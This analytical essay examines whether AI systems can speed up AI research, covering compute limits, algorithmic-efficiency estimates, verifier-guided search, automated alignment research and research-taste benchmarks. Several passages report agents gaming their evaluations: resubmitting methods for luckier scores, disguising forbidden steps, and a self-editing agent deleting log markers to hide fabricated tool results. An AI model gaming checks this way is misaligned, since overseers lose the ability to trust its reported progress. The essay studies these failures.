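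Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if training compute is distinguished from research compute. Epoch AI estimates that the chips OpenAI used to run its models in 2025 could perform about $10^{25}$ operations a day, so $10^{26}$ operations would have taken them ten days. A company with that much capacity can run many experiments alongside each final training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers, and the public figures don't show how much goes to experiments. But if spending grew much faster than the largest training runs, the number of full-size experiments Anthropic could afford has risen,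 contrary to what Whitfill and Wu assumed for earlier years. Growth in research compute would then have contributed a good deal to recent algorithmic progress, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without such growth.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency measure how much less compute a developer needs each year to get the same result. One of the broadest comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the paper uses a statistical model to place many benchmarks and AI models on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models never tested on the same benchmark. It then estimates how much of the models' improvement came from more training compute and how much from better software. Epoch AI's summary of the work, published under the same title,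 reports that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares models from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the compute needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. For each capability level, it uses the most compute-efficient model to have reached that level so far. A commenter on LessWrong objects that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient algorithms with a great deal of compute, so later models could easily match them with less.

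| What the estimate covers | Yearly fall in compute for the same result | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Training language models, 2012–2023, gains independent of scale | 1.09-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The same, with gains that depend on scale | 2.1-fold | Gundlach and colleagues |
| The same period, from published models | 2.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on a science test, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | figure used by Tadepalli |
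| Training frontier models, all software improvements | about 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 |
| Matching an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | MIRI |

Over three years, the lowest of these rates gives a 30 per cent gain and the highest a 216,000-fold gain. Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. A company that is catching up already knows that a result is possible and often how somebody achieved it, so its progress is a poor guide to how fast the leaders can find something new. The sixfold figure is closer to the rate required in models of an explosion, but it comes from years in which training compute also grew, so it may include gains that would not be possible with fixed compute. The lowest figure understates progress because it leaves out the immediate benefits of running a new algorithm on large existing computers.

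### Ways round the bottleneck

Defenders of the argument from speed can accept that experiments are essential and still deny that limited compute will hold AI researchers back, because they expect those researchers to learn more from the same chips.

Researchers with limited compute can run smaller experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued the training innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each innovation. RMSNorm, which keeps the signals inside a network at a stable size, took about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, so $10^{26}$ operations would be enough for some 700,000 projects like it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined,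 yet smaller developers like these stay fairly close to the frontier by using compute more efficiently. But they can also build on the leaders' discoveries, which an AI researcher at the frontier can't do. And Gundlach and colleagues found that RMSNorm and similar changes bring modest benefits that don't depend on scale, so small experiments may be good at finding gains of that kind but poor at finding another advance like the Transformer.

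Small experiments would also have to keep shrinking. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed value of $x$, however large, doesn't change whether an explosion occurs. If labour is useless without experiments, the smallest informative experiment has to halve in size each time the AI workforce doubles. Starting from runs of $10^{26}$ operations, twenty doublings would shrink it to $10^{20}$, less than the compute behind RMSNorm, and each of those small runs would have to be as informative as a full-size one. More efficient algorithms don't automatically make this possible, because they improve small runs and frontier models by the same proportion.

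Choosing experiments better would help even if they stayed the same size, but the gain depends on how much researchers waste now. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, knowing in advance which ones will work would make research ten times as productive. If researchers could also stop each run after a tenth of its length without losing information, the gain would be a hundredfold. To go further, AI systems doing research would need ideas that bring larger improvements than human researchers' ideas do, which demands much more than avoiding failures.

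An AI researcher could find some of the gains that depend on scale by extrapolating from small runs. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM was visible in networks small enough for a university to train, and Gundlach and colleagues used that trend to predict the gap at frontier scale. If their method is reliable, an AI researcher could use it to spot the next such algorithm with little compute. An unreliable method would weaken their evidence that gains depend on scale.

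The extrapolation would have to be very accurate. If an algorithm's advantage grows as a power of compute and researchers extrapolate it across six orders of magnitude, an error of 0.05 in the exponent doubles or halves the predicted advantage. Most of the individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured were smaller than that, at less than a factor of 1.5. The field has already made a mistake of this type. In 2020 a team led by Kaplan, then at OpenAI, published rules for dividing compute between larger models and more training data. Later researchers found that the rules were wrong partly because they were based on small models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a developer following those rules at 2023 scale would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one using the corrected balance.

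Simulation would have to go further and predict the outcome of a training run using much less computing power than the run itself. Researchers would still need real runs to check the predictions, especially for designs unlike any the simulator had learned from.

Both extrapolation and simulation need a quantity to predict, usually pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text and follows smooth trends as compute grows. But it misses much of what developers now improve. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 against 149, although differences in how Anthropic tested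 the models make these scores less comparable.

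## Direction as a target: how a loop tells an improvement from a change

A company that can't judge its models by pretraining loss needs another target. Without one, the no-target version of the objection from direction applies. Much of the evidence on how well targets work comes from AI agents that try to raise a score.

### Propose, check, keep, repeat

Most automated research systems run the same cycle. A generator, usually a language model, proposes a change to a program, a proof or a training method. A verifier checks the result. If the change passes, the system keeps it and builds the next proposal on it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng et al., 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, calls the mechanism that carries out these steps the "improver".

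The generator can be wrong most of the time if the verifier is reliable. Suppose that one proposal in a hundred makes a program 5 per cent faster and the other 99 make it slower. If the verifier accepts only the improvements, a thousand proposals yield ten, which together make the program 63 per cent faster. A system that accepts every proposal makes the program much slower, and generating proposals faster makes this happen sooner.

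Chan and colleagues expect companies to automate AI research before most other work, partly because it has many clear measures of success. But few of these measures are fully reliable.

### Speed and direction in one formula

A short calculation shows how the accuracy of a verifier trades off against the number of attempts. Suppose that a system generates $n$ candidates, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Measure both score and true quality in standard deviations from the average candidate, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a useless one. If the two are jointly normal, a candidate that scores $s$ above average is on average $\rho s$ better in true quality. For the winner, this gives

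$$\text{expected gain} = \rho \times m(n)$$

where $m(n)$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Candidates | $m(n)$ | Gain at $\rho = 0.2$ | Gain at $\rho = 0.5$ | Gain at $\rho = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 2.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 1.93 | 3.08 |
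| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.97 | 2.43 | 3.89 |

Selecting from ten candidates with a good verifier ($\rho = 0.8$) gains 1.23 standard deviations, compared with only 0.77 from ten thousand candidates and a poor verifier ($\rho = 0.2$). It would take more than a billion candidates to match the first gain with the poor verifier. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the gain by half, whereas doubling $\rho$ doubles it.

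Speed helps much more when it is used to run successive rounds. If each round starts from the last winner and the candidates vary as widely as before, ten rounds of ten candidates gain 3.1 standard deviations even at $\rho = 0.2$, compared with 2.0 for a single round of a hundred at $\rho = 0.8$.

Speed can also improve the verifier. If random noise is the only thing wrong with a score, testing each candidate 43 times and averaging the results raises $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.8. A system that can run 10,000 tests could then compare about 230 candidates and gain 2.2 standard deviations instead of 0.77. But averaging doesn't remove an error that recurs in every test, such as a benchmark's bias toward long answers.

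The formula leaves out the resources that testing uses. It also measures gains relative to the average candidate, so it misses the benefit of a generator whose average proposal is better. A large number of candidates helps more than the table indicates if a few are extraordinarily good, and less if they are near copies of one another. The most serious problem is that the formula keeps $\rho$ the same however hard the system searches.

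### Goodhart's law

A search for high scores finds good candidates, but also ones that the verifier overrates. If the scores have a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$ with true quality, the top scorer among 10,000 candidates scores 3.85 standard deviations above average but is only 0.77 standard deviations above average in true quality, so a company that trusted the score would overestimate its progress fivefold.

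The problem gets worse when the generator receives its scores and adapts to them, because it then produces more candidates that the verifier overrates. For example, an agent that has to make a program pass a set of tests may write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers. The score goes up, but the program is no better, and $\rho$ falls. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

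In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a loop accepts false improvements. For 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest cover. The loop used the same evaluation examples in every round to decide which changes to accept. Sun and colleagues then checked the accepted changes on 50,000 examples that the search had never used. Under the worst of the selection rules they compared, 20.7 per cent of the accepted changes were not real improvements.

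The paper's own procedure, REUSE, shows the generator only which change passed, if any, and never the scores. It also requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. REUSE accepted no false improvements, but its final program was only about as good as those from the best other methods, so false improvements did little lasting harm in this experiment.

Stronger evidence requires more test tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 pass-or-fail tasks, the old and new versions of a system get different results on a tenth of them, and the risk of accepting any false improvement during the whole run is limited to 5 per cent. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the test can reliably detect a gain of about 1.2 percentage points in the first round. By round 200, after ten accepted changes, it can detect only gains of about 4 points or more. Restoring the original sensitivity would take 11 times as many tasks.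 The faster a loop runs, the sooner somebody has to supply new benchmarks.

### AlphaEvolve

In mathematics and programming, some verifiers are close to perfect. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system of the same name that searches for better programs. It keeps a population of programs and gives some of the best to Gemini language models, which write modified versions. An evaluator, itself a program, runs and scores each version, and the next round builds on the high scorers. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, fewer than a method from 1969 needed.

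*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. It usually evolved programs that searched for solutions, rather than the solutions themselves. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, so one slow call to a language model could start a quick search through millions of possibilities.

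The choice of score made a large difference. For a problem about cylinders that all touch one another, the obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch. A score based on the distances between them worked better because it also rewards near misses. Some scores left loopholes. When a function had to be positive everywhere, an evaluator that checked only certain points could accept functions that were not positive between them. In another problem, AlphaEvolve found only mediocre constructions until the mathematicians told it what size was achievable. It then found constructions of that size without being told how.

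Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. In such cases, defining the target is a large part of the research.

AlphaEvolve has also contributed to its own successors. It made one routine in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by only 1 per cent because the routine accounted for about a twentieth of that time. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the company regularly used the system to design its AI chips, and that the system had found better rules for managing a computer's cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. In each case, AI sped up AI development, and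 engineers could measure success directly.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, OpenAI ran a far larger search. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000, is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that it can. In their solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest and creates a vortex that shrinks as its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Credit is in dispute because OpenAI began after hearing rumours that turned out to concern work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge.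 OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem in under four days. At the speed of human thought that Epoch AI assumes, that is more than 2,000 years of full-time work. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). This result is the best single piece of evidence for the argument from speed. People had worked on the question for about 90 years, and a huge amount of machine thinking settled it once the model was good enough.

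OpenAI's staff still guided the search, even though the agents had an exact target. Lean can confirm a finished argument, but it doesn't measure how close an unfinished one is to working, so the agents had nothing like AlphaEvolve's scores. The staff asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. After about 100 agents had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, the staff moved agents over from other prize problems and gave them that solution. They also used an AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

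A proof checker also confirms only the statement it receives. The official versions of the problem that ask for a breakdown allow an outside force, and the agents' solution uses one. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the question they care about.

### Ten failures and their benchmarks

Few research goals can be checked as exactly as a proof in Lean. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack cheap, clear evaluators. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, falls in between, because many known failures have benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested what agents can do with these benchmarks on ten failures in small open models, including deception, made-up claims and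 sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read about earlier methods, proposed a new one, had a monitor approve the code and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate evaluator then measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks, and took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 60 per cent. The evaluator also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one further benchmark secret from the agents.

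The best method for each of the ten failures closed part of the gap, from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a measure of success), and also improved the model on the secret benchmark. When the agents had only one benchmark to work on, the gains did not carry over to the secret one, so the result depended on people having put together several different measures of each failure.

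Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each had up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was the best of about 150, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge biases it upwards. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With four methods, a typical number of human ideas per failure, the top score would be about 1 standard deviation above. Results on the secret benchmark confirm that the agents' methods work, but the size of their lead over the human ideas is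 less certain.

Once the agents had a target, human direction added little. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own starting point.

The agents also exploited the scoring. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In other attempts, agents imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of these attempts became a reported method.

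An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). The new title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, and this restriction is the study's main limitation. For a failure that is new or too rare to have a benchmark, the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". Tests for failures that emerge only over days of work would also take far longer than half an hour. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a report on three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, adds that the available metrics often don't capture what the task is meant to achieve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

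### Agents that rewrite themselves

In recursive self-improvement, the researcher improves itself. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that edits its own code. The agent is named after a theoretical machine that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version on a benchmark instead. It changes its tools and working methods but not its underlying language model.

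Zhang and colleagues ran the system once on SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real software projects, and once on Polyglot, a set of smaller tasks in several programming languages. Each run produced 80 new versions. They then tested the best agent from each run on the other benchmark.

| Agent | Solved on SWE-bench | Solved on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Best agent from the SWE-bench run | 50.0% | 28.9% |
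| Best agent from the Polyglot run | 24.5% | 30.7% |

Practice on SWE-bench improved performance on Polyglot almost as much as practice on Polyglot itself, but only 15 per cent of the possible gain carried over from Polyglot to SWE-bench. SWE-bench tasks often require changes to several files, while most Polyglot tasks involve only one, so the narrower target may have produced a less general agent. The two runs also used different language models for testing, which could explain part of the difference.

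Another run aimed to stop the agent from inventing the results of tools it had never used. The program put special markers in its log whenever a tool ran, and the evaluator counted a fabrication if those markers appeared in the model's ordinary text. One version earned a perfect score by removing the markers, without stopping the fabrication. The best honest attempt scored 1.67 out of 2, so a system that went by the score alone would have kept the version that removed the markers.

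*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a target closer to AI research. Its system, AIDE², rewrites an agent that trains models, designs algorithms and improves other agents. The agent can see one score while it works, but AIDE² uses a hidden score on separate data to decide whether to keep a rewrite. Every version has the same budget, so a larger budget can't explain a higher score. In eight days AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the hidden score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

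The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which had played no part in the selection. On a further set of tasks, the share in which the agent exploited flaws in its score fell from 55 to 32 per cent. Optimising a score doesn't have to make an agent better at gaming it, at least when a hidden score determines the final selection.

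None of this shows whether the loop's improvements help it improve further. For that, a better research agent also has to be better at improving research agents, a distinction Liu and colleagues also emphasise. Srikanth and colleagues tested this by having an improved version of the agent do the rewriting and comparing it with the engineers' agent in the same role. After three runs each, the average scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and they call the result inconclusive. More runs would have been too expensive. This target is the most relevant one for recursive self-improvement, but it is among the slowest to measure because every data point requires a whole run of the loop.

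### Search without an objective

Evolution produced eyes, wings and human brains without aiming at any of them, which challenges the idea that improvement needs a stated target. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 2015 book by the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, generalizes this argument. The steps that lead to a great discovery seldom resemble it, so a search that rewards only resemblance to the goal discards the steps it needs. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze can get stuck in a dead end right beside it, while a robot rewarded for reaching new places eventually gets out.

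The Darwin Gödel Machine supports part of this argument. It keeps an archive of all its working versions and can build on any of them, not just the best. The lineage of its best SWE-bench agent twice passed through versions that scored worse than their parents. A variant of the system that always built on its latest version performed worse. But variety isn't always the limiting factor. Chen and colleagues found no link between how widely their agents explored and how much they improved.

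All these searches still involve selection. Evolution has no purpose, but it filters out every organism that doesn't reproduce. Because mutations are random, it took nearly four billion years to produce a species that does science. A search for novelty needs a measure of novelty, so the designer of the maze program has to decide to count the robot's position and not the number of times its wheels turn. The Darwin Gödel Machine archives only agents that can still edit code and picks parents partly by their benchmark scores.

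*SelfSearch* (2026) comes closest to doing without a target. Its agents rewrite their own code using records of earlier rewrites, and they receive no score as a reward. After only ten generations, the agents beat the original on average in all six combinations of language model and benchmark. However, they could run local checks of whether their changes worked, and the language model had already learned a great deal about good code in training. The researchers also needed benchmarks to tell that the agents had improved.

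Science has no overall target, but it has many local ones. An experiment can contradict a prediction, and other scientists can find an error in a proof or decline to build on a result. AI research works in much the same way. No single number measures intelligence, but a laboratory can check whether a new method lowers the cost of training or solves more problems. A machine told to become more intelligent therefore has something to aim at. These local checks are imperfect, but they are enough for progress as long as their errors don't build up.

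Evolution is still weak evidence for a take-off, because a search without an objective produces new things without moving toward any particular result. The argument from speed requires each system to be better at AI research than the last, but most evolutionary lineages never came near human intelligence.

Better proposals can greatly reduce the number of trials. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used small language models and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and more detailed feedback, and needs thousands. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with a cheap one inside AlphaEvolve. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls on an easy problem but still cost less overall. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions.

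## Direction as judgement: choosing what to try

A verifier can only choose among the ideas it receives, so checking could not have found the constructions that AlphaEvolve's cheap model never proposed. Deciding what to propose takes research judgement, often called research taste. *TastyBench*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, compares choosing a problem to picking a mountain, and designing experiments to picking a way up. The third part of judgement is interpreting the results.

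An AI system may be good at one part and poor at another. Mistakes also become apparent sooner in some parts than in others. A badly designed experiment can fail within hours, but it may take years to recognise that a problem was not worth working on.

### Designing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight problems in AI research. They keep these problems secret so that models can't learn the answers in training, but they published a similar one that they didn't use. The goal is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from an unfiltered pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed script trains a small model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts other text.

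Jaffe and Sherburn separated judgement from programming by having the tested model only describe experiments. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it on one H100 chip and reported the results. Each attempt could use the chip for up to 40 hours. The 24 experts worked under the same conditions and had no AI help in planning. At least two experts attempted each task, and their best attempt became the baseline.

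Judgement is measured by the compute it saves. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a company could pay for 32 runs for the price of one expert attempt.

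Such a multiplier would ease a shortage of research compute, because halving the compute needed per result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. In Ryan Greenblatt's equation for software progress, research compute has an exponent of 0.45, so a multiplier of 2.3 makes progress about 1.45 times as fast.

Final scores improved much more slowly. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, the models' results doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break in the trend. Both trends can hold because returns diminish on a fixed task. A model that matches the expert's final score after 10 hours, and gains only another 5 per cent in the remaining 30, has a compute multiplier of 4 but a final score of 1.05. Models' ability to surpass experts has improved far more gradually than their speed at matching them. A take-off depends heavily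 on that ability, since each generation has to improve on the best existing system.

A critic could say that all this is optimisation, not taste. The problem is given, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and the model only has to improve the score. Jaffe and Sherburn provide some evidence for this view. They had another model, Fable 5.0, compare 540 final submissions with the existing literature, and it found no new component in any of them or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. The better submissions mostly combined published methods.

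But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent tuned a standard recipe, 72 per cent combined known methods and 8 per cent modified one. The tasks evidently reward skilled use of known methods, so they can't show whether a model could come up with the next Transformer. They are better evidence of whether it could make the many small improvements that make up much of AI research.

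Jaffe and Sherburn also ran four of the tasks without telling the models how the hidden score worked. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that it guessed was similar to the hidden examples, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Building a usable test is partly a matter of judgement, and the newer model seems to have been better at it here.

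Researchers can also save compute by skipping experiments whose results they can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. Today's models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing the previous score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models will have closed 90 per cent of the gap by October 2030, a far slower pace than that of the compute multiplier.

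### Reading results

If a change to a training method has no effect, the new version will still score higher than the old one in about half of single, noisy comparisons. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

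A much larger experiment provides similar evidence. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for research papers. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents at 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small open language models, and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

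The agents handled numbers well. When some of them recomputed headline results from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. They were worse at interpreting the numbers. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68 per cent presented the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. At one point agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and called the result a "collapse" of self-improvement.

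Agents did better when they could test their doubts. Those that reviewed only the text of 16 flawed drafts caught the flaw in 11, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A guest editor then turned 276 criticisms from reviewers into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion. In AI research, extra compute can therefore make up for some weakness in interpreting results, though it has to come from the same supply as the compute for experiments.

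### Choosing problems and approaches

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the research that AI agents proposed with what researchers went on to do. They gave the agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They then checked how many ideas in papers from January to August 2026 also appeared in the proposals. An "idea" covers the problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and rare matches count for more than common ones.

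Researchers seldom match one another's ideas. The 2026 papers shared only 11 to 14 per cent of their content with other 2026 papers. The agents' idea matching reached 18 per cent of this human level, so their average was around 2 per cent.

The AI proposals matched the papers' problems far more often than their solutions. For example, some language models consist of many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time, but fetching the right ones into memory is slow. One 2026 paper retrained the part of the model that picks the experts to favour those already in memory. An AI proposal for the same problem left the model unchanged and added a system to predict which experts it would need next. Another AI proposal did suggest the paper's approach, but this was rare. Producing up to 17 times as many proposals hardly helped, because the matches levelled off well below the human level.

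Eleven reviewers then scored 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. They gave the proposals 50 points out of 100 for expected success and the papers 71, although the two were almost equally well presented. Proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest, at 47.

This comparison puts AI at a disadvantage in several ways. Reviewers compared untested proposals with published ideas, which had already been tried and had worked well enough to publish. They also guessed that 86 per cent of the proposals came from AI, which may have affected their scores. The six models were mostly small, cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rather than the leading models of late 2026.

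*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) did test leading models in political science. Nineteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, read summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder and then proposed studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared each proposal with a condensed Snyder paper, without knowing the source of either. They preferred GPT-4's research designs only 9 per cent of the time, but preferred almost every 2026 model's designs to Snyder's. The newest models had learned to look for natural experiments, in which an accident of law or history separates cause from effect. Most models still lost to Snyder on the value of the question.

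These results seem to contradict *IdeaTaste*, where the agents were closer to people on problems than on approaches. The difference in models probably explains some of this, and the standards differ too. An agent can choose the same problem as a human researcher but ask a worse question, and it can design a better study than the published one. Many of Snyder's papers are also decades old, so the models could use methods that became common only later.

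Progress in AI safety is especially hard to score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The benchmark, published in August 2026, has 92 pairs. The best model, Fable 5, got 60 per cent correct, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers.

Even 60 per cent may overstate the models' ability. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times out of twenty. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if they all guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60 per cent would be about 40 per cent. In Fable 5's favour, its score rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it thought for longer, and rose by as much in a second version of the test. Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026 and reported that two newer models scored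 near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*).

### Is agreement with people the right standard?

The human figure of 77 per cent needs to be interpreted as carefully as the models' scores. Baig and colleagues started with ten researchers who rated 135 proposals, and reached that level of agreement only by discarding most of the comparisons.

| Comparisons included | Agreement with other researchers |
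|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion in pairs | 49% |
| After discussion, rater strongly confident | 68% |
| Benchmark pairs: rater strongly confident, and scores at least two points apart out of five | 77% |

Experienced researchers agreed on an ordinary pair of proposals about half the time, as expected by chance. Some had misread a proposal. More often, they expected different results from the same experiment or disagreed about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubts that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

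Hall and Myers ran into the same difficulty. Their human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better, so a model has nothing definite to learn from them. Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a research question partly because a person asked it.

Even when people agree, they may be wrong. In *IdeaTaste*, Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched among the fewest and was rated 47, close to the human papers at 49. For decades most AI researchers regarded neural networks as a dead end, so a model that always agreed with the field would have avoided the approach that now dominates it.

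Expert opinion still has some value, though. Zhong and colleagues found that reviewers gave higher expected-success ratings to proposals that matched a human paper, without knowing which ones did. Models also still need such filters. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,099 real proposals to test whether models can spot a flawed method before anyone uses compute on it, and Zhong and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models rate unsound ideas as sound.

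The results of trying an idea are a better standard than people's opinions of it beforehand. Zhong and colleagues mention earlier work by Chenglei Si and others, in which experts at first favoured AI ideas over human ones, but the advantage narrowed once people tried the ideas. *TasteVal* uses outcomes, which is its main strength, but it can do so only because it fixes the problem in advance.

This matters less for recursive self-improvement than for political science. A company that wants a better model already has a broad aim, and it can measure the results of many choices within that aim in weeks or months, such as whether to work on the training data or on the network's design. But it has little except opinion to help it decide whether to abandon language models for something else.

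### Many copies with the same taste

Some data now support the worry that AI researchers will repeat one another's projects. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports that when 120 agents each chose an AI safety project, their choices were as crowded as if they had divided evenly among about 60 projects.

Suppose that $n$ agents choose independently among $k$ equally popular projects. The expected number of different projects is

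$$D = k\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{n}\right)$$

When Fantl's agents used a weighted random draw, they spread out much more, as if over about 890 projects. The formula shows how much this could matter as the number of agents grows.

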